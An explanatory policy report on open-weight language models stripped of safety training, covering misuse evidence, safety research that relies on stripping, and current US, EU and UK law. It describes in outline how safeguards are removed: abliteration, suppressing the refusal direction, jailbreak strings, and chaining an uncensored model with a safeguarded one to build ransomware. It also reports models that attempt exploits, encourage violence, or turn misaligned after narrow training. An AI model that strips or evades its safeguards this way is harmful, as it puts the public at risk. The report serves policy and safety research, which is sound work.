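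Government testers have found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop exploits. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot was then serving, with its safety training intact, and found that its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. It completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

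### What people have done with them

Tech Against Terrorism records real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Its published totals do not separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots, so the number of cases that involved a stripped model is unknown and could be zero. The deaths are linked to cases in which attackers used AI, but the victims might have died even without it.

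Some of the best-documented misuse involves closed models. Anthropic has described a spying campaign whose operators used its hosted model to carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. If they had run a stripped model on their own machines, no company would have had those records. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted models and are a poor guide to which kind criminals prefer. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because the companies monitor and block them.

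Stripped models could probably do the most everyday damage through fraud, since a convincing scam message takes only fluent writing. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams and blackmail well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Even good data would not easily show the effect of stripping, because a model that still has its safety training may refuse to write a scam but agree to write a polite message from a bank, and the criminal can supply the false account number.

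Laboratory work has shown how a stripped model could help someone make malware even if the model is not very capable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites researchers who produced ransomware by getting a basic version from an uncensored model and improving it with a stronger model that still had its safeguards. They needed the uncensored model only for the basic version, which the stronger model would have refused to write. The work does not show that criminals use this method.

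### Sexual images are a different case

The clearest harm from altered open models comes from image generators. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man, alleging that he had used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of sexual images of children. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reported that researchers had found models on Hugging Face that would make sexual images of real people without their consent.

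Harm is easier to trace to the software with sexual deepfakes than with bomb plans, which harm no one until a person carries them out. A deepfake can harm its subject as soon as it circulates. The software makes the image itself, and many users could not have produced a realistic one by hand.

This evidence is hard to apply to stripped language models, and Sokhansanj left image generators out of the count for related reasons. Image generators tend to be much smaller than language models, so people commonly alter and run them at home. People who want such images may also train the generator to depict a particular person or act, which adds an ability instead of removing a refusal. A law against stripping language models would not cover most of this conduct, but a law against making or sharing the images could apply regardless of the software used.

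### Efficiency or transformation

Whether stripped models will make terrorism much worse depends partly on how terrorists choose their tools. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do. They consider many of the predicted threats still hypothetical and based on worst-case reasoning. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

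The director of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like mundane tools, they should like a leading open-weight model that has been stripped and runs on private hardware. It would be cheap, simple and adaptable, and it would leave no account or log for anyone to inspect.

The weakness in this reply is that no single stripped model is yet cheap, simple to run, private and highly capable. The small ones that run privately on a home computer are cheap and simple but contain less knowledge. The leading ones need hardware that is expensive and hard to run. Renting access to one requires an account with an operator who may keep records. A terrorist in 2026 must therefore give up some capability, convenience or secrecy. That protection is temporary if small models keep improving, and a well-funded group could already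 pay for the hardware.

He argues more convincingly that a model might most help someone who is radicalising alone by taking the project seriously, correcting small errors and talking the person out of second thoughts. Arguments about uplift often focus instead on a single piece of information, such as a missing step in making a weapon. The model that answered yes to "Should I do this?" at NCITE's demonstration gave similar encouragement, though to a staffer who had no intention of acting on it. The benchmark could not measure this effect because it tested each model with one message at a time. Many small nudges could plausibly add up over months of conversation, but ordinary chatbots can also encourage people, and it is unclear how much worse a stripped one would be.

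In computer security, sceptics can cite Saxe (2026), who observes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for years, yet attackers have not completely revolutionised their operations. He also thinks that defenders have more people, more computing power and control over the software under attack. But he concedes that removing a model's safety training and training it further for attack can make open-weight models more useful to attackers than closed ones.

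In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted that April because of its hacking ability. He also argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks in October made him less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

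Lambert is optimistic mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to the page, avoid detection and do something profitable with the files. Each step gives defenders a chance to interfere. But if writing the exploit used to be the hardest step, making it easier could still increase the number of attacks considerably.

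### What would show that stripping caused harm

A ban on stripping prevents harm only where the stripping made a difference. Most measures of uplift compare a model with a search engine, which shows whether AI helps at all. To judge a ban, it is better to compare the stripped model with whatever else the same person would have used. That might be the original model prompted with a false story about research, an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or a base model that someone has trained to follow instructions. If one of these would have worked just as well, the stripped model could have been used in a crime without making the crime more likely.

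To show that a stripped model caused harm, investigators would need evidence that the offender used one, that it gave help the offender could not easily have found elsewhere, and that without that help the crime would have failed or done less damage. None of the published counts, tests or incident totals described here shows all three for even one attack.

This absence of evidence is a reason to doubt that older, smaller stripped models have caused many serious attacks, but a much weaker reason for confidence about the models of late 2026. People have been downloading stripped models in large numbers since at least 2024, and police seize computers, so if the older models had caused many serious attacks, some of the evidence should have surfaced in court by now. But private use is hard to observe, and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct, so a good deal of misuse could go unseen,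 particularly with models as new as GLM-5.3.

Researchers could reduce the uncertainty with controlled experiments instead of waiting for more crimes. They could give comparable groups of novices the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group would use a stripped model, another the original, and a third only ordinary search. Researchers could then estimate what stripping adds by comparing the first two groups' results, provided that people using the original model could rephrase their requests as a real offender would. Tech Against Terrorism compared models with search results, and FAR.AI compared models before and after stripping, but neither measured what people could accomplish with the models.

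## Which safety research depends on removing safeguards?

A total ban on stripping would block some of the research needed to judge the ban. For example, researchers could not legally strip a model to compare novices using it with novices using the original. Other safety research depends on stripping to very different degrees. Researchers have to try to remove a safeguard to test whether it resists removal, but to train a filter they only need samples of harmful text, which they can get from any model that will generate them.

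Researchers could sometimes use a substitute. A developer could lend them a helpful-only model, or they could strip only small models that are too weak to do much damage. They could also strip and study large models inside a secure facility and leave the weights there, but a total ban would need an exception for this.

### Testing whether a safeguard holds

Tamper testing depends most on removing safeguards, because the experiment consists of trying to strip the model. In September 2026, Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University published a defence that edits a finished model's weights to protect it against abliteration. Voss (2026) reports in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* that the defence cut the success rate of a standard attack on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%. Against an automated stripping tool, the rate fell only to 18%, from 88.7%.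 A team that tested only the standard attack would have missed that the tool succeeded ten times as often against the defence.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors. After abliteration, the newer Olmo model still refused 36.9 percentage points more often than the older one. With another stripping method, the newer Gemma model refused 26 points less often than its predecessor. Only four of the ten comparisons showed a clear difference, and in three of those the newer model was harder to strip. These results would have been hard to predict without actually stripping the models.

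A helpful-only model can't be used to test whether a safeguard resists removal, because it has no safeguard to attack. Small models are good for developing a defence, but results vary so much between model families and methods that success on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. The tests could be run in a secure facility, since testers can delete the stripped model once they have measured it. But fewer people would then attack each defence, and independent testers have often broken defences that their inventors thought were strong.

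### Finding how refusal works

Researchers have to suppress a pattern inside a model and check whether the model still refuses to show that the pattern causes refusals and doesn't merely accompany them. Arditi and colleagues identified the refusal direction this way. They suppressed it while the model was running, without changing the weights, and showed that editing the weights has an equivalent effect. The basic experiment therefore doesn't require stripping as defined here, though a loosely written law might still cover it.

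The finding also helped explain how adding a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request can jailbreak a model. Arditi and colleagues compared strings that worked with random strings of the same length. The random strings left the refusal direction active, while the effective ones largely suppressed it and drew the model's attention away from the request.

Some of this research only involves reading a model's internal activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured how similar the directions for different types of refusal are. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals caused by a missing ability or a vague request.

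Small models work well for studying refusal. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with as few as 1.8 billion parameters, and they used one of that size to study nonsense strings that suppress refusal. They warned that their findings might not hold for much larger models. A helpful-only model could be a useful comparison, but research on refusal still needs a model that refuses.

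### Measuring the worst a model could do

Before they release a model, developers want to know how much it could help someone who misuses it. They had often estimated this by counting the unsafe requests the model refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this count describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore attacked a nearly finished copy of the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models before release.

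The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without weakening its other abilities. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They trained the biology version with a web browser and on specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes to find. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

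On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

To decide whether these scores were alarming, the researchers compared them with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged unable to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On average, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these tests and three to five points better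 than a leading open-weight model from DeepSeek.

Performance on hacking improved much less. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help. Extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Many of the failures came from managing time badly or stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking skill.

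Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not let people do much more than they already could with other models. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models it used for comparison the same extra training as gpt-oss. With that training, they might have matched or beaten gpt-oss, which would make the added risk look even smaller. But "worst case" in the title is too strong. The training data was limited, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out, so a skilled attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that if each release is judged against existing models, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Open-weight models have improved so much since August 2025 that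 the reassuring result does not apply to those of late 2026.

Refusals can also get in the way of safety research that isn't about misuse, as one smaller experiment shows. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining and wanted to know whether this had reduced the model's knowledge. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. They trained both not to refuse, because a refusal can look the same as a lack of knowledge. The two performed about equally well, so the cut seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss's knowledge.

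A helpful-only model from the developer is the best substitute for stripping in this kind of work, and OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 in its biology comparisons. Outsiders could also train a published base model to follow instructions, though the result would probably be less capable than the developer's finished model. Small models are poor substitutes because they know less. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that larger Llama 3 models did better on questions about hazardous chemistry, so testing the 1-billion-parameter version would not have shown what the 405-billion-parameter version could do.

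A secure facility suits this research well because it involves a few very capable models whose stripped versions should not leak. Unlike a loan scheme, the facility could also test models whose developers refuse to cooperate. For example, Anthropic tested a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, with its safety restrictions removed, and Z.ai had no obvious reason to help.

### Writing examples for filters

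A filter learns to recognise dangerous requests and answers from examples, which a safety-trained model will often refuse to write. In 2025 work on filters, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had language models generate training examples from written rules about what was allowed and forbidden.

The choice of model matters little for this purpose. A helpful-only model is ideal, but an open-weight model that rarely refuses may be good enough without having its safety training stripped. A small model can probably write believable threats and scams. Realistic examples about weapons need a more capable model, and generating them in a secure facility would be sensible because they could be dangerous.

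Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, told NPR that law enforcement may also use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. This requires a model that will play the attacker, but again, its safety training does not have to be removed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to do one thing badly can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They also behaved differently from models altered only to accept harmful requests.

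This research does not require stripping safety training. It examines how a narrow change affects the rest of the model, and any loss of refusals is a by-product. Researchers can do much of it on small models, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's servers. A helpful-only model would be a bad starting point for studying how ordinary safety-trained models go wrong.

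Stripping is itself a narrow change, and it too seems to have side effects. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for them in a task where there was nothing to refuse. A Gemma model, a Qwen model and an abliterated version of each played the research director of an investment fund. They read the same briefings and predicted whether shares in 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. Over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction, the four models made 21,600 decisions, and the originals never refused.

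The abliterated Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model did so 7.4 points more often. Each pair saw identical evidence, and the abliterated versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain the gap. The abliterated versions were no better at predicting prices.

Fafuła also asked each model to criticize its own decision in one sentence. Both abliterated versions used fewer words expressing doubt. In Qwen, these fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per hundred words. But the models' numerical confidence ratings, on a scale from zero to one, fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If abliteration had only made the models speak more freely, both ratings should have moved in the same direction.

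The finding about optimism is the most solid, since Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. A second prediction, about very low confidence scores, failed, and Fafuła settled the list of doubt words only afterwards. All the decisions came from one task in Polish, and one supplier had abliterated both models by a procedure that is not fully public. Fafuła also had to discard a whole run because the downloaded Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. Other studies of downloaded stripped models may contain similar unnoticed mistakes.

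Arditi and colleagues had already seen a smaller side effect of abliteration. Most abilities survived, but scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They suspected the scores fell because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. Fafuła's result is harder to explain that way because share prices are not close to those topics.

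The side effects of stripping matter less in studies of what a model can do. If a stripped model can answer a difficult biology question, then somebody can get that answer from it, whatever else has changed. Side effects matter more when researchers want to know whether the *original* model would encourage a user to commit violence if it did not refuse, because the stripping itself may have made the model more likely to do so. Helpful-only models don't fully solve this problem, because they have had different training too. Researchers can reduce the problem by stripping the same model in several ways and checking whether the results agree.

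### Why researchers want independence from developers

If researchers could legally study unrestricted models only when the developer agreed to lend them, the developer would choose who checks its claims. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss supported a release that OpenAI wanted to make, and Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 reflected badly on a competitor. Both may well be right, but they would be more convincing if people with no stake in the outcome could repeat them.

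Much of the relevant work has come from outside the large companies. Arditi was an independent researcher when he led the 2024 study, with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, although one co-author worked at Anthropic. The study estimated that removing the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5 in computing. Fafuła is also an independent researcher. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek-R1 with allowing outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the best available.

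Restrictions on closed models can also hinder legitimate work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked Hugging Face with tens of thousands of automated actions. The guardrails of American models hindered the defenders, and they turned to a Chinese open model. This is a strong argument for having open-weight models, but it supports stripping safety training only if the open model would also refuse.

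A closed model used as a research assistant could do worse work on some kinds of safety research without any indication that it was doing so. A laboratory might then abandon a good idea because the model had tested it badly. Stripping safety training would not necessarily help, because it removes refusals, and a model can do poor work without refusing. But the possibility is a reason not to make all safety research depend on a few companies' models. With open weights, researchers can at least look inside the model for the cause.

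Weidmann made a more political argument to NPR, that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. His claim goes well beyond what the research shows, but a ban that exempted only large developers would let them strip safety training from models while forbidding universities to do the same.

### Arditi's divided view

Research on stripping safeguards can also make stripping more common. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues conceded that their method made stripping slightly easier, but argued that it would not substantially change the risks of open-weight models, since people could already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. They also hoped that showing how weak the safeguards were would lead to better policy and research.

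They were right that determined people had other methods, but convenience seems to have mattered more than they expected. According to NPR, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, outnumbering models stripped in other ways. Many of their makers could have used fine-tuning instead, but probably not all of them would have bothered.

Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Arditi had mixed feelings about these models. That seems fair, because the paper gave the Carnegie Mellon team a specific weakness to defend against and everyone else a quicker way to remove a model's safety training.

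### What a total ban would stop

If a country banned both stripping safety training from models and possessing stripped models, with no exemption for research, independent tamper testing there would stop. The Carnegie Mellon researchers could still invent a defence, but they could not legally test whether it worked. Studies of stripped models already in circulation would also stop, including Fafuła's and the tests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. So would tests like those Anthropic ran on a competitor's model, unless the competitor supplied a helpful-only version.

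Under a ban, testing for the worst a new model could do would move into large laboratories. A developer doesn't have to strip its own model if it keeps a copy from before safety training, and it could invite outside testers on its own terms. Much of the research on filters would also move there, since the big companies already have models that will write the harmful examples this work needs. Outsiders could continue some of both kinds of research with base models or with open-weight models that seldom refuse.

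Under a ban, researchers could still compare patterns of activity inside models. They could also still suppress refusals in a running model if the law covered only changes to the weights. Work on emergent misalignment would continue if the offence required an intention to remove refusals. Without that requirement, a cautious university might forbid any fine-tuning that its researchers expected to weaken refusals.

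## What does the law say now?

As of 6 December 2026, no statute in force in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to make it an offence to strip safety training from a language model. This is less certain for individual American states, which have been passing AI laws quickly, and for smaller countries. Some existing laws protect other functions against removal, usually the marking of AI-made content. Others forbid adapting software for a particular kind of crime. Some licences forbid users to remove safeguards, but a licence is a private agreement, and breaking it is not in itself a crime.

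Wright reported that the startup Abliteration openly advertises access to stripped models. This suggests that the company doesn't expect to be prosecuted, but it doesn't prove that selling such access is lawful.

### What American criminal law covers

American criminal law mostly punishes what a person does with a model. A fraudulent email can be wire fraud whether a person or a model wrote it, and breaking into a company's network violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with or without help from AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. None of these crimes depends on whether the model's safety training was removed.

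The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't cover stripping itself. It forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have, whereas someone who strips a downloaded model is altering their own copy on their own machine. They probably wouldn't break the Act even if the model's licence forbade the change. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break this law by using it for an improper purpose.

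Someone who strips a model's safety training for a criminal can be guilty of aiding the crime, but prosecutors must show that the helper intended to further it. Publishing the stripped model for anyone to download would not normally show that intent. A separate federal law forbids teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular student intends to use it that way. The law might cover someone who gave a stripped model to an acquaintance who had announced a bomb plot, but probably not someone who uploaded the same file for strangers.

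A person who plans a crime alone with a model may not have broken any law yet. Federal conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and a model isn't a person. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime. Garbarino's question about kidnapping a member of Congress was a demonstration, but someone who asked it in earnest might also commit no crime until they started to act on the answer.

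### No federal duty to build in safeguards

No general federal statute requires developers to make their models refuse dangerous requests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were still debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A ban on stripping safety training would therefore protect safeguards that developers don't have to include.

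The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but a company that advertises a model without refusals and then supplies one has not deceived its customers. The commission can also act against unfair practices, but only if it shows a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and the likely victims of a stripped model are often not the company's customers.

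*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models, and they don't forbid members of the public to alter a copy of a model.

### California's protection for AI marks

California protects one built-in function of AI systems from removal. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) covers publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Developers must make these systems put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not text, so that people can identify the output as AI-made. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed these duties until 2 August 2026.

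A developer that licenses such a system must require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function. If the developer learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer mark content, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and state or local government lawyers can seek a court order against a licensee that doesn't. A developer that violates the act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

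A law against stripping could work in a similar way, protecting refusals instead of marks. But California punishes the licensee only for using the system after losing the licence, not for making the change. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with common open-source licences. Apache 2.0, for example, lets anyone modify the work and calls its copyright grant irrevocable. A developer covered by the act might have to publish its weights on other terms.

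From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also applies to model hubs, which are websites that offer the weights of generative AI systems for download. A hub may not knowingly offer a system that does not place the marks the act requires. If it learned that someone had disabled the marking in an image generator, it would have to stop offering that version. This duty does not cover refusals, so the hub could keep hosting a text model stripped of its safety training.

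### SB 1047 and the removal of safeguards

California's legislature came closer to regulating stripping in SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's June 2024 definition of a "post-training modification" included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model", along with fine-tuning and connecting the model to tools, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

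The bill would have made the original developer responsible for guarding against such changes. Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it, and any copies under its control, against unsafe modification. Before releasing the model, the developer would have needed reasonable safeguards to prevent both it and its "derivatives" from causing a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A copy stripped of its safety training by abliteration or modest fine-tuning would have counted as a derivative. The developer would also have had to report a critical failure of the controls on modifying the model within 72 hours, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of such a harm.

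The bill would almost never have imposed duties on people who stripped a model's safety training. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned one of these models would have counted as a developer only if they used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch.

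In August 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, added a permanent exemption for anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model. Arditi and colleagues had estimated that stripping the safety training from a large model would cost $5, far below that threshold. Calvin, who worked for an organisation that sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it created no new criminal liability.

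The August amendments also covered cases where a "bad actor" modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. Calvin explained that the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm, and not if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. Judging how much harm stripping does requires a similar comparison, but the amendments would have used it to assign liability.

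In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to a rule on stripping that sets its threshold this high, since the most common stripped models in the 2025 count had only about 8 billion parameters.

### The bills before Congress

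*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress to regulate advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no offence for members of the public who modify a published model.

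The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most stripped models would probably fall outside this definition. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took around $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

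The definition is less clear for someone who strips a much larger model. The count of computing power includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other "substantial modification" that "the developer applies", so a stripped copy of a frontier model still seems to be a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" must have trained such a model with the required computing power, and on the most natural reading, someone who made a small change to another company's weights has not done so. If a court read the text more broadly, stripping the model would still be legal, but that person would have to publish a report on the stripped model's capabilities, restrictions and risks when deploying it.

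The bill also treats unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions unauthorised access and theft of weights but leaves out modification. If an open-weight model's licence lets anyone alter the weights, stripping the safety training is presumably authorised. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the developer might have to report each stripped copy it learned about. That would probably produce many reports of little use, and nothing in the definition suggests that the drafters had published weights in mind. A separate requirement to protect weights from unauthorised changes applies only to nonpublic weights.

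The July text also uses "substantial modification" to mean a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and adding a way to fine-tune the model. The developer would have to publish a new report before making such a change. The regulator would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more detailed criteria, which might clarify whether removing safeguards counts.

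The commerce secretary could also order a frontier developer to restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wilfully violating an order would be a crime. An order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it would not be addressed to people who already had them.

The July version of Trahan's bill would have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on developers but still let them regulate how people use and deploy AI. A state law that banned users from stripping safety training might therefore have survived. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three current proposals. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

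Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A stripped copy of an approved model might need its own approval, depending on whether the law treats it as a new model. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government's existing review should also cover open-weight models. It acknowledges the objection that people can remove these models' guardrails, sometimes within minutes. Reviewers could partly meet this objection by also testing a stripped copy.

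Two proposals from 2026 are called the SAFE AI Act. The one that Hashim and colleagues compared is a House discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of it on 19 November. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. A standard could require safeguards that resist stripping, but it would bind the developer rather than the person who strips the model. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

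The other is a Senate bill, S. 5057, introduced on 21 July. According to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's main purpose is to prohibit the use of certain AI models across the federal government. Such a ban would not stop a private person from altering a model.

Ball, an AI policy writer, has drafted a model federal statute with a simpler rule for modified models. Whoever fine-tunes a model's weights becomes the developer of the result. Someone who strips a model's safety training by fine-tuning would therefore be responsible for the stripped version, but abliteration involves no fine-tuning and might escape the rule. The rule would also have little effect on hobbyists, because the draft's transparency duties apply only to the largest developers.

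### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies the model can become a provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

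Stripping a model comes nowhere near that level. Using the same rule of thumb as before, the computing power $C$ for training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so $N$ cancels out when the two amounts are compared:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

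If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to pass the one-third mark. Stripping its safety training with 10 million tokens would use only one 500,000th of that amount. Abliteration would also fall far below the mark.

A regulator could try to treat a particularly dangerous stripped model as an exception to the one-third figure, because stripping could raise a model's systemic risk considerably while using almost no computing power. The Commission calls the figure indicative, and its guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. But anyone who relied on the published figure would have a good argument against an exception, and the Commission chose to measure computing power partly because that is easier than judging risk.

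Becoming a provider would not make stripping illegal either. The modifier's duties would cover only the modification and would mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. If the model posed systemic risk, the modifier would also have to assess and reduce that risk, which would be difficult while publishing a version that refuses nothing. People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes are exempt from the Act's duties on users.

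Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures against non-consensual images. Under that exemption, someone who removed the measures from an image generator and offered it to the public could turn a lawful product into a prohibited one. The ban does not cover a language model that no longer refuses requests about explosives or hacking.

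EU law on hacking tools may apply to some stripped models. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally making or supplying a program designed or adapted primarily to commit certain computer crimes, if the maker or supplier intends it to be used for them. A model tuned and sold for ransomware attacks might qualify. A general-purpose stripped model would be a much harder case, because its primary purpose would be difficult to identify.

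### British offences for adapting tools

The United Kingdom has several offences that cover making or adapting a tool before anyone uses it. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program or data, intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The Fraud Act 2006 has a similar offence for articles intended for fraud. A person who strips a model's safety training to run a scam could therefore commit a crime before sending the first message.

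Both offences depend on what the person intended, knew or believed, so they would not cover someone who stripped a model out of curiosity or to write violent fiction. It is less clear whether they cover someone who publishes a stripped model with no particular crime in mind. That person may well suspect that somebody among thousands of users will misuse it, but a court might not accept this general suspicion as a belief that the model was likely to be used for hacking.

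The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains an offence closer to a ban on altered models. It forbids people to possess or supply an AI image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, or to make or adapt one for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Ministers bring much of the Act into force by separate regulations, so prosecutors have to check that the offence was in force on the date of the conduct.

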